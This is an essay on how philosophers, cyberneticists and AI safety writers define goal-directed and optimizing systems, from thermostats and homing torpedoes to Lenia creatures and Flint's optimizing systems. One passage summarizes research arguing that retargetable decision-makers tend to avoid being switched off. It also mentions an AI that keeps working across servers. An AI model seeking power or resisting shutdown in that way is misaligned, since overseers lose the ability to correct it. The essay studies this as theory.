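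The agent and its environment are two coupled deterministic machines. An observer chooses a "good set", the combined states of agent and environment that count as satisfactory. The agent is a good regulator if some nonempty "regulating set" of combined states lies within the good set and is closed, meaning that a system that starts in it never leaves.

In a simple example, a thermostat controls a room whose temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The sensor reports "low" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20 and "high" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches the heater on at "low", switches it off at "high" and leaves it unchanged at "middle". The good set is every state with a temperature from 18 to 22. Starting at 19 degrees with the heater on, the room warms to 20 and then 21, where the heater switches off. The room then cools through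 20 to 19, where the heater switches on again. These four combined states form a regulating set.

We can use the regulating set to define the thermostat's beliefs. In each of its states, the thermostat believes possible the temperatures that occur with that state in the set. With the heater on, it believes that the room is at 19 or 20, and with the heater off, at 20 or 21. These beliefs list the possible temperatures without assigning them probabilities.

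The beliefs also update sensibly. A thermostat that has the heater on and believes the temperature is 19 or 20 should expect 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reports "high", only 21 remains possible. The heater turns off, and the new belief, 20 or 21, includes 21. This belief is vaguer than it could be, which Virgo and colleagues allow as a form of forgetting. They do not allow a belief to exclude a temperature that the evidence leaves open.

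This holds beyond the example. The regulating set is closed, meaning that every combined state in it leads to another in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to saying that if the environment is in a state the agent believes possible, its next state will be one the agent then believes possible. The good set translates in a similar way into a "normative map", which lists the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal. By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied.

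The thermostat also shows how much this notion of a model differs from Conant and Ashby's. At 20 degrees the heater can be on or off, so the room's temperature doesn't determine the thermostat's state, and the thermostat is not a simplified copy of the room. It still has beliefs about the room in the new sense. The theorem also applies when the good set concerns the agent's own condition, such as an animal's body temperature, and the beliefs are still about the environment.

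Some of these models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues consider a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, however complicated that belief may be. It always "believes" that conditions are right for the door to stay open. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, since each clue changes which possibilities the attributed beliefs allow. The doorstop shows why the new theorem doesn't imply Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and without one the theorem puts the doorstop and the detective in the same class.

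### Why the bridge does not join the two definitions

The theorem leads from a fact about dynamics to an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, and back. The dynamical and predictive definitions of a goal are still not equivalent, because the theorem uses less than either definition requires.

Under a dynamical definition, a goal-directed system must return after a disturbance. A regulating set only has to be closed, meaning that whatever starts inside it stays inside. If an observer declares the resting place of the ball on the level table good, the ball is a good regulator of its own position, although it wouldn't return after a push. Basins of attraction are closed sets, but many closed sets are not basins of attraction.

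The theorem does not require the interpretation to predict well. To find a regulating set, an observer must already know how the agent and its environment behave together, and so has nothing left to predict. Attributing beliefs to the doorstop adds as little to "it stays put" as it did for the lectern. Conversely, a goal describes the mouse that goes to the cheese eight times out of ten quite well, but the mouse is not a good regulator if one miss counts as failure.

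The observer also chooses the goal, though the dynamics limit the choice. The observer cannot treat the thermostat as a good regulator that keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees, because every path leaves 20 at the next step. But any good set that contains the four-state cycle is allowed, including the set of all possible states, which brings back the triviality problem. The observer also chooses the regulating set, and choosing the largest one for the range from 18 to 22 degrees gives the same thermostat vaguer beliefs.

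| Regulating set | Belief with the heater on | Belief with the heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 |
| Largest | 18, 19, 20 or 21 | 19, 20, 21 or 22 |

According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer chooses where to draw the agent's boundary, what to treat as its goal, and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. Once the observer has made these choices, anyone can calculate whether the interpretation fits, and everyone should agree on the result. In this sense the patterns that permit an interpretation are real, as Virgo and colleagues say, citing Dennett. But fit alone is a weak reason to accept an interpretation, since every deterministic machine has one that fits perfectly.

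They suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role, such as scoring the choices numerically or prioritizing self-maintenance, so that the good set contains the states in which the system still exists. Self-maintenance is a natural choice for an organism, but a stone also continues to exist, and a machine may have been built for a purpose unrelated to its survival.

Another possible restriction is that the attributed model must match the real environment. If the awning's sensor is right nine times out of ten, this leaves only the interpretation that the awning aims to provide shelter. But if an installer had wired the sensor backwards by mistake, the same restriction would require us to interpret the awning as correctly providing shade, and we could not say that it was trying to keep the rain off and failing.

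## Feedback and return to a target, from 1943 to artificial life

Dynamical definitions of goal-directedness are based on what a machine does when it is off target, not on what it believes. The modern ones go back to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for working out where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says this project led to the short paper in which Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth tried to make purpose a respectable scientific idea.

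Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's flight is not active, because the stone does not supply the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. The signal from the target arrives before the correction, so the future does not have to influence the past.

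"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses a torpedo that homes in on a ship as its main example of a machine with a purpose of its own. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock itself has none, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun has none either, since someone can just as well fire it at random.

The ball in the valley is harder to classify. Its distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back, which looks like negative feedback. Only the requirement that behaviour be active could exclude it, because its energy came from whoever lifted it. But Rosenblueth and colleagues allow an active object to store energy received earlier, as a ball on a hillside arguably does.

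Feedback can also fail. Suppose a machine steers towards a light and at each step corrects its course by *k* times its current error, *e*. Its next error is then (1 − *k*)*e*.

| k | Starting error | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |

Zero error is an attractor if *k* lies between 0 and 2. Above 2, every correction overshoots by more than the last, and the machine misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is plainly trying to drink, yet the movement has no attractor at the mouth. Under a definition based only on the movement, the act would not count as purposeful. Rosenblueth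 and colleagues can still say it has a purpose, because they hold that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact.

### Who picks the goal?

The words "may be interpreted" leave a lot to the observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition is vague but keep it because they find the concept useful. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objects that on their definition even a motionless object "behaves" if other things move around it. He adds that they never explain "correlation", which ordinarily means only some mutual relation, and everything ends up in some relation to something else. If a clock's battery runs out at midnight, for example, its hands stop in line with each other, and an observer could call that the goal. Taylor argues that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human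 purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes their best-known example, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to our analysis whether the car is driven by a person or by mechanical sense organs and controls.

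The example makes a good case for analysing people and machines in the same way, but it assumes that the car is chasing the man. The car might instead be following the white line he is running along. We could find out by having him jump aside, and the test would work equally well on either driver. Taylor's objection is therefore strongest against a definition based only on where a system ended up, and weaker against one based also on where it would have ended up if disturbed.

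*Analysis of Purposive Systems*, a 1978 article by the control theorist William Powers, gives another reason to think that observers can't freely choose which goal to attribute to a system. Powers argues that a natural control system can be organized only around effects on its own inputs, because nothing else can matter to it. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat, the heater switches off and the room gets cold, while the temperature at the sensor stays close to 20 degrees. By this standard, the thermostat was controlling the sensor's temperature all along, and the warm room was the householder's goal.

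### A gun, an aircraft and three valleys

Gerd Sommerhoff, a science teacher in Britain, tried to remove all interpretation from the definition of goal-directedness. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), he defined a relation called directive correlation, which holds, for example, when a gun tracks an aircraft.

Suppose a plane can fly down one of three valleys, A, B or C. The gunners detect it as it enters. By the time the plane is halfway down its valley, the gun is pointing at the end of one of the three valleys. The shell then either hits or misses.

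| | Gun points at A | Gun points at B | Gun points at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane in A | hit | miss | miss |
| Plane in B | miss | hit | miss |
| Plane in C | miss | miss | hit |

In Sommerhoff's terms, the plane's entry point is the coenetic variable, a common cause of what the environment does and what the system does. The gun's aim and the plane's position are directively correlated with respect to a hit if two conditions hold. First, a different entry point would have changed both the plane's position and the gun's aim. Second, every resulting pair of position and aim leads to a hit, and no other pair does.

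A gun that always points at B fails the first condition, even when it hits. A shell powerful enough to destroy planes in all three valleys fails the second, because the aim makes no difference. The gun needs no signal from the plane after firing, so the definition also covers a case that Rosenblueth and colleagues had trouble with, a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that the snake cannot correct its movement. They call the strike purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also write that all purposeful behaviour may require signals from the goal at some time.

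Whether these conditions hold depends on what would have happened under other circumstances, so two observers can check it and should agree. But one of them still has to name the outcome. Suppose a fault makes the gun point at C when the plane is in A, at A when the plane is in B, and at B when the plane is in C. The gun's aim is then directively correlated with the plane's position with respect to a particular kind of miss. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, raises the same problem for this whole family of definitions, which count a broken system as directed at the wrong goal.

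### Nagel and the pendulum

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the most influential account of this kind in 1961 and revised it in 1977. He requires a goal-directed system to have plasticity, meaning it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistence, meaning it adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. One of his examples is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

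A marble in a bowl also satisfies both conditions, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back after a push. Nagel recognized that almost any process that restores an equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, and the concept would not distinguish goal-directed systems from the rest. He therefore required the variables controlling the system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this requirement because its angle determines the force restoring it to the vertical. For a mass *m* at an angle θ from the vertical, that force is mg sin θ, where *g* is the strength of gravity. By contrast, no law of nature ties the amount of water in the blood to how hard the kidneys are working.

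Bedau tests several readings of this condition. Requiring only two independent variables excludes the ideal pendulum but lets in one that hangs from a rubber band, since the band's length varies with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum but lets in a steel one above a magnet, where gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water level. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces doesn't work either, because a goal-directed system works by matching its restoring forces to the disturbances.

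Nagel's final version allows this match as long as the system's own structure produces it. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine by cutting the steam as the engine speeds up. If someone unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the weights. Bedau replies that the marble in the bowl passes this test too, because shattering the bowl also removes the connection between pushing the marble and its return.

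Bedau is right about this. The force on the marble depends on the shape of the bowl just as much as the governor's effect depends on its linkage. An engineer could reverse the linkage, so that the governor speeds up an engine that is already too fast, or turn the bowl upside down, so that a small push sends the marble over the edge.

Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value. He also rejects the idea that the marble lacks a goal because nobody is interested in where it ends up. Undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. Another response is to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and say that the marble has a very small amount of it. That would answer Nagel's worry that the concept would be useless, but only if someone could say what the degrees measure.

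### Missing goals and unwanted results

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties, one of which is that the goal may not exist. A cat can wait at a mousehole with no mouse inside, but under the 1943 definition its goal would have to be a relation to a mouse. Under the same definition, a homing torpedo in an empty sea would have no goal.

A defender of the dynamical definition can reply that the goal depends on what the system would do. If a ship were within range, the torpedo would turn towards it from many starting positions, and we can describe this tendency even when no ship is there. The reply works less well for an inventor who is trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine could not exist in any surroundings, so no dynamics lead to it. To identify this goal, we need to know what the inventor believes, so the dynamical definition is no longer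 enough by itself.

A system may also pursue something real that it never gets. Bedau notes that such definitions require only that a system oscillate around its goal or approach it ever more closely. But a greyhound chasing a mechanical hare does neither if the operator keeps the hare ten metres ahead. The greyhound reliably maintains a distance of ten metres. Stopping the hare would show that this distance isn't the greyhound's goal, so here, too, the definition has to cover situations that don't normally arise.

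Scheffler's other difficulty is that a state a system reliably reaches may not be its goal. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps the liquid in a wall thermometer at a certain height. If we warm the thermometer with a hand, the heater does nothing to correct the reading, so we can tell that the liquid's height is not the goal. No similar disturbance rules out death as a goal. Every animal dies, whatever its starting point and despite all sorts of interference, so death would seem to be an attractor with the largest possible basin.

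### Far from equilibrium

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) treats a goal as an attractor. From this he derives the older criteria of plasticity, persistence, equifinality (reaching the same end from different starting points), negative feedback and the concerted action of a system's parts.

Heylighen adds that the attractor must be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no flows of energy or matter remain to drive change. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape only while wax and oxygen flow into it. This requirement excludes the ball, which needs no energy to lie at the bottom of a bowl and which, in Heylighen's view, isn't goal-directed in the intuitive sense. It also excludes death, since a dead body drifts towards equilibrium. Alex Flint's definition for AI systems has no such requirement.

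Heylighen's condition works better here than Nagel's, but a flame still satisfies it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, although the standards by which each succeeds or fails come from different places. Someone chose the thermostat's temperature, whereas the cell's needs follow from how it keeps itself alive. They object to treating the restoration of an attractor as enough for agency, which they think also requires a system to anticipate possible futures. They are more willing to describe goal-directedness itself in Heylighen's terms.

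Permanent attractors also fit everyday goals poorly. A cat, for example, leaves the mousehole once it has eaten. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat goals as transient attractors, linked as means and ends to the organism's self-maintenance.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) raises the boundary problem in a more fundamental form. A goal-directed system goes from many possible initial states to few final ones. The basic laws of physics don't merge different states in this way, so the information about where the system started must pass to something outside it. For instance, when the ball comes to rest, friction has warmed the ground and the air, and their molecules carry traces of its path. An observer who counts those molecules as part of the system no longer sees many states converge on few, because each initial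 state leads to a different final one. The paper concludes that whether a physical system is goal-directed depends on what we define as the agent.

### Creatures without energy

*Lenia* is a computer simulation that resembles the Game of Life but has continuous values. Each cell on a grid has a value between 0 and 1. At every step it takes a weighted average *U* of its neighbourhood, and a growth function *G* turns this average into an increase or decrease:

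new value = old value + Δt · G(U), kept between 0 and 1,

where Δt is the size of the step. Under some settings, small blobs keep their shape and glide across the grid. Researchers call them creatures, although nothing in the rule mentions them.

In May 2026, *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* tested how four of these creatures react to places from which they receive no information. The simulation left these hidden cells out of the average and rescaled the rest. If 30% of a neighbourhood's weight falls on hidden cells, for example, the sum over the visible cells is divided by 0.7. A hidden region therefore differs from an empty one, whose zeros would count towards the average. The simulations started each creature in the middle of each of ten environments, facing in each of 360 directions, and ran for 2,000 steps.

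They judged whether a creature had survived by comparing shapes in a way that ignores position and heading. They listed a grid's nonzero values from highest to lowest and took the average difference between two such lists. For instance, the lists (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) are 0.1 apart. They computed a typical list from 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature and used the distance to the furthest snapshot as the limit of normal variation. A disturbed creature had recovered once its average distance from the typical list over five consecutive frames fell within this limit. It had failed to recover if it died, leaving almost nothing on the grid, grew without bound, or turned into something else.

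Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions, and the researchers named this tendency agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. The most successful, *Orbium*, travelled straight until a hidden region came within range of its cells, then turned aside, more sharply as it got closer. Another sometimes collapsed into a pulsating form and set off again in the opposite direction. A third often slid along the edge of the region, and the fourth usually died on contact with it.

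The researchers then hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each point of each creature's body in turn. A patch on the right generally made a creature turn left, and vice versa. The spots that caused the sharpest turns lay next to those that killed the creature or prevented its recovery, and creatures turned sharply only when they took a long time to recover and became badly distorted on the way. The creature that usually died in the first experiment was vulnerable along most of its front, so it had little chance to turn before a hidden region destroyed it.

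The researchers explain these results in terms of attractors. Each creature's attractor is a family of states with the same shape in every position and heading. After a disturbance, the dynamics restore the shape but not the heading, so a creature can recover and end up facing another way. The researchers suggest that its goal may be to keep its shape, with avoidance as a by-product. The creature that slid along edges is some evidence for this, because its turns were comparatively weak and it was the only one that no patch killed, although some patches made it explode or change form. If avoiding hidden regions were a separate goal, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend on how close the creature comes to destruction.

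*Orbium* also comes close to satisfying Sommerhoff's definition. If the hidden region had been on its other side, *Orbium* would have turned the other way, and turning towards the region would often have been fatal. The researchers stress that a creature's dynamics could instead have turned it towards the danger. They chose the four creatures from a catalogue of stable moving patterns, so the experiment can't show how common such competence is.

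Heylighen's condition is hard to apply to *Lenia*, which has no variable that plays the role of energy. Its creatures are neither near equilibrium nor far from it, so his definition excludes them, however flexibly they recover. Counting the power used by the computer that runs the simulation would include them, but it would also include a marble in a bowl simulated on the same computer. Whether or not that power counts, the condition can't distinguish between the two simulated systems, as it was meant to do for such cases.

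The researchers would prefer a single scale, with the ball near the bottom and more versatile systems above it. They suggest basing it on properties such as the number of ways a system can change while staying in its attractor and the shape of the basin near its edge, but they leave open whether such a measure is possible. Complexity alone isn't enough. A steel pendulum above three magnets can come to rest over any of them, and its three basins interlock so finely that a tiny change in where it starts may change where it stops. Yet the pendulum still doesn't seem to have a goal, just as it didn't with Bedau's single magnet.

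## Flint's definition of an optimizing system

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) had already sketched a scale of this kind, with a ball in a valley near the low end of the scale and a robot well above it. Flint brings the older idea of systems that return to a target into AI safety and calls it optimization. He defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction into a much smaller target set, and that keeps this tendency when disturbed on the way.

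One of his examples is a group of builders sealed in a chamber with food, tools, materials and a blueprint. The chamber tends towards states that contain a house matching the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. Bouncing billiard balls have no such tendency, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a satellite, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

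Whether a satellite counts as an optimizing system depends on what the system includes. As one reader of the essay pointed out, a satellite with thrusters that correct its orbit does return to its orbit. A satellite that meets a little air slowly spirals down, and since it ends up as wreckage on the ground from a wide range of orbits, wreckage would count as its target.

Flint contrasts his definition with an earlier one from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky measures how unlikely it would have been, without optimization, to get an outcome the agent likes at least as much as the actual one. Flint asks whether the system would still have reached its target if it had been disturbed.

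Yudkowsky counts the improbability in bits. Suppose someone who likes heads leaves ten coins on a table, nine of them heads up. Of the 1,024 possible arrangements, 11 are at least as good, so the score is log₂(1024/11), or about 6.5 bits. The calculation needs a probability for each outcome in the absence of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls these probabilities a default distribution. The score for a ball at the bottom of a valley depends on this default. It is high if the ball could have been anywhere, even if someone put it there, and close to zero if the default includes gravity.

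Yudkowsky also uses his measure to decide when the intentional stance is worth taking. He thinks the stance is better than a mechanical explanation when we can disturb a system in ways that make its intermediate steps unpredictable, but can still predict a narrow range of final outcomes. This is close to Flint's definition as seen by an observer with limited ability to calculate.

### Computing the square root of two

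Flint's first example is a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving an estimate downhill on some function. The function here is (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2), and the program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate. Each step therefore replaces *x* with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

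The program starts at 1 and stops when the slope is almost zero. Flint points out that the program will still arrive at √2 if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. He says the first guess can be "any number whatsoever" and takes the basin of attraction to include every number the computer can represent.

The basin is in fact smaller. The following figures are not in the essay but follow from its code.

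| Estimate after overwriting | Next three estimates | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008, 1.012 | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23, 4.70 | √2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, −4.74 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46, 3.81 | √2 |
| 23 | −25.48, 40.51, −225 | none (the estimates grow without limit) |

The estimate keeps its sign as long as x² is below 252, so positive starting values up to about 15.9 lead to √2 and negative ones of the same size lead to −√2. For starting values between 15.9 and about 22.4 in size, where x² reaches 502, the estimate changes sign at least once while shrinking, and the number of changes determines which root it reaches. Beyond 22.4, every step overshoots by more than the last. An estimate of 0 stops the program at once, because the slope is zero there too.

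The limits also depend on the step size. With a step of 0.01, the rule becomes x(1.08 − 0.04x²), and the basin shrinks to about a third of its former width.

| Step size | Positive starts below this reach √2 | Starts larger than this diverge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.9 | 22.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Near √2, a step of size *s* multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 16*s*. The error therefore changes in the same way as in the machine that steers towards a light, with *k* = 16*s*, and √2 stops being an attractor once *s* exceeds 0.125.

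Flint could answer that the target set may have more than one member, and count both roots. The basin would then extend to 22.4 in each direction, except for isolated values that lead exactly to zero. But anyone who wanted the positive root could get the negative one from a starting point inside the basin. The example still supports his view that a basin is a fact about a system, because anyone who has the code can work out where the basin ends. It also shows that a careful author can easily overestimate a basin, even in a program of a few lines.

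### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems by three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo and still head for the same target, and how large those disturbances can be. Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system.

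Vanessa Kosoy observes in a review of the essay that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system will by definition still go to the target. Robustness therefore describes how far the basin extends in each direction.

A ball in a valley recovers from changes in its position and speed, but not from a barrier across the slope or from being carved into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so Flint places the ball and robot together higher on his scale than the ball alone. But cutting a wire or changing one bit of the robot's code may disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Adding the robot therefore widens the basin in some directions and narrows it in others. Flint gives no rule for combining these differences,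 so his scale ranks two systems clearly only when one withstands everything that the other does.

The robot and ball have high duality, since the robot clearly moves the ball. A tree has very little duality, because no part of it makes the rest grow. The tree as a whole grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may sprout a new trunk after being cut down. Even its DNA is not a separate controlling part, since nearly every cell has a copy and damaging a few copies makes little difference to the tree.

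Changing the sign of a few calculations in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. Without the robot, no microscopic change to the ball would make it go to the highest point. The tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. A thermostat is easy to retarget, since a slight turn of the dial is enough. Retargetability distinguishes the thermostat from the ball, which many dynamical definitions do not.

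Retargetability lets people point a system at their own goals, but it is also part of an argument that such systems are dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) builds on a proof by Turner and colleagues that, for most reward functions, the best policies include staying alive or keeping options open. The paper extends this result from perfect optimizers to a wide range of decision-making procedures. Roughly, the reasoning is as follows. Suppose we can set a robot to go to any of ten rooms, and entering one of them switches it off. Nine of the ten settings then make the robot avoid being switched off. This argument counts settings, but a developer doesn't choose among them at random.

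### Bottle caps, livers and chess sets

Daniel Filan noted that some definitions absurdly classify a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it confines water to a small part of the space it could otherwise occupy. On Flint's definition, a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The basin of attraction is therefore no larger than the target set.

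A reader objected that Flint had simply chosen a basin equal to the target. She imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so that all the water in a sealed room would eventually collect in the bottle. The definition can handle this objection if we ask whether any larger set of states leads into the target. Such a set exists for the one-way cap but not for an ordinary one. It seems reasonable to treat the two caps differently, since the one-way cap would need a power supply to work without breaking the second law of thermodynamics.

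A harder case is an AI system that tries to keep the pieces of a chess set exactly where they are, but stops trying as soon as anyone moves one. If we record only the positions of the pieces, it behaves just like the bottle cap. It can count as an optimizing system under the definition only if we also record the people in the room. The system then has a larger basin, because it turns many states in which someone is reaching for the board into one in which nobody is near it.

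In his other example, Filan asks whether the liver is an optimizer that works towards a high bank balance, since a person whose liver fails can't earn money. Flint replies that the optimizing system is the person together with the economy, and the liver is one of many parts it needs. He compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He recommends no longer asking which part is the optimizer and asking only about the system as a whole.

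This advice avoids some pointless disputes, but an engineer who finds that a system is heading toward a harmful outcome has to know which part to change. Retargetability gives a partial answer. Damage to the liver can stop someone from earning money, but no small change to it would make them try to give their money away. Some small changes to the brain might. Looking for the part that the system cannot repair works less well. A reader who liked that idea found a counterexample in an AI system that runs on several servers and keeps working when one of them fails.

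### Answers in one step and goals without an end

Some programs minimize a function by solving an equation for its lowest point instead of approaching it gradually. One reader thought these were clearly optimizers and doubted that a definition based on movement over time could include them. Another replied that the memory reserved for the answer can contain anything before the program runs and contains the right answer afterwards, so many starting states lead to one final state.

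This reply is too broad, because it applies to almost any program. Suppose the input *c* and the memory for the output *x* each hold a number from 0 to 255, which gives 65,536 possible states. A program that minimizes (x − c)² always ends with *x* equal to *c*. Another program writes 7 to *x* whatever the input. Both programs take 65,536 states to 256, so comparing the sizes of basin and target cannot show which of them solves the problem. Sommerhoff's account of the gun and the aircraft can distinguish them, because if the problem had been different, the first program's answer would have changed to fit it, while the second program would still have written 7.

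Other goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible is never satisfied with a given speed, and Flint acknowledges that a bank balance has no upper limit. An observer could count every speed above 200 kilometres an hour as the target, but that threshold would be arbitrary. Several readers, including Kosoy, preferred to replace the target set with a utility function. This handles such goals naturally, but it brings back the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function. Requiring the system to regain high utility after disturbances rules out some of these functions, but not those that reward whatever the system does next.

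### Entropy and the cooling bar

A metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other soon reaches a uniform temperature. This happens from almost any starting distribution of heat, so uniform temperature looks like a small target set with a very large basin. Is the bar an optimizing system under Flint's definition?

Whether the target is small depends on how we count the bar's states. For example, a bar might have 100 atoms, 50 in each half, with 50 hot and 50 cold overall. The target is an even temperature, which we can define as between 20 and 30 hot atoms in the left half. If we describe the bar only by the number of hot atoms in its left half, the target covers 11 of the 51 possibilities, or about 22%. If we count every arrangement of hot and cold atoms separately, it covers about 97% of them.

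Flint uses the second kind of counting for the universe as a whole. The universe is moving towards maximum disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are already close to that, so he concludes that it is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. A random configuration would almost certainly be in the target, so the process achieves little that chance would not. The reader who proposed the one-way cap found Flint's conclusion odd, since a process that gets nearly everything into its target might seem very powerful.

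Counting atoms causes more trouble for the examples Flint wants to include. He insists on describing even a computer by the physical configuration of its atoms, so that the description includes the part that does the optimizing. But the convergence disappears under that description, as it did for the ball once an observer counted the molecules it had warmed. The computer's waste heat carries traces of every estimate it has overwritten, and a growing tree's waste heat carries traces of its earlier states.

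Yudkowsky explains how optimization is possible under the second law of thermodynamics. Forcing a switch on when we don't know how it is set requires getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps by radiating a photon of waste heat. The world has then become more orderly from our point of view because we care about the switch and not the photon, whereas a being that cared equally about every detail of the universe could never improve anything.

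Every machine in a sealed box eventually runs down and decays, so Flint suggests either assuming an external source of power or asking only where a system goes within a limited time. Even with these changes, the convergence appears only when we describe the system by some of its variables and ignore the rest, and the atoms don't determine which ones to ignore.

### Adding bits that do nothing

We can inflate a system's apparent power by our choice of variables. Suppose we add *n* bits to the description of a system, and the dynamics reset them all to zero at every step. The bits can start in any of 2ⁿ combinations, so the basin of attraction becomes 2ⁿ times as large. They always end at zero, so the target set keeps the same number of states. Ten useless bits make the basin 1,024 times as large relative to the target, and a hundred make it about 10³⁰ times as large. Robustness also increases,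 because each bit is one more thing we can disturb without lasting effect.

A program that keeps setting a variable to zero has the same property. It takes 256 possible states to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to one if it has 64, although setting the longer variable to zero is hardly a greater achievement.

The observer can prevent the inflation by specifying the target before counting states. If the target is "the ball is at the bottom", and the extra bits may have any value, then the target set also becomes 2ⁿ times as large and its size relative to the basin doesn't change. The basin grows relative to the target only if the target requires the extra bits to be zero. The observer therefore has to say which variables the goal concerns before the definition can measure how strongly the system pursues it, because nothing in the dynamics distinguishes useless bits that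 happen to return to zero from memory that a program is supposed to clear.

The reader who raised the objection suggested choosing the simplest description of the system's possible states. Simplicity depends on a language or a prior, as it does in the agent-device test, so the observer would still have to choose one. The reader hoped that two observers might still agree to within a constant, as they do on the lengths of programs under the invariance theorem, but suspected that no such result exists. Another suggestion was to consider how many other optimizing systems would have the same target, which would require a way of counting systems.

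### Attractors and agents

Readers also asked whether a large black hole turns its galaxy into a system that optimizes for a larger black hole. Most stars would keep orbiting it, as the satellite orbits the Earth, so the basin of attraction is smaller than the galaxy. But matter that comes close enough falls in from any direction, and Flint's definition seems to apply in that region. If so, the black hole ranks near the bottom of the scale, like the ball, because no small change could give it another target.

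Flint treats goal-directed agents, such as a robot that moves a ball to a certain place, as a subset of optimizing systems, which also include trees. An AI system may belong to neither class; his example is a network that recognises faces. Kosoy objects that he doesn't explain what distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems. She notes that his definition also covers bacteria spreading an infection, runaway global warming, and a bubble of altered vacuum that would, in theory, keep expanding from a particle accelerator. Putting all of these in one class with a dangerous AI system gives little help in dealing with any of them.

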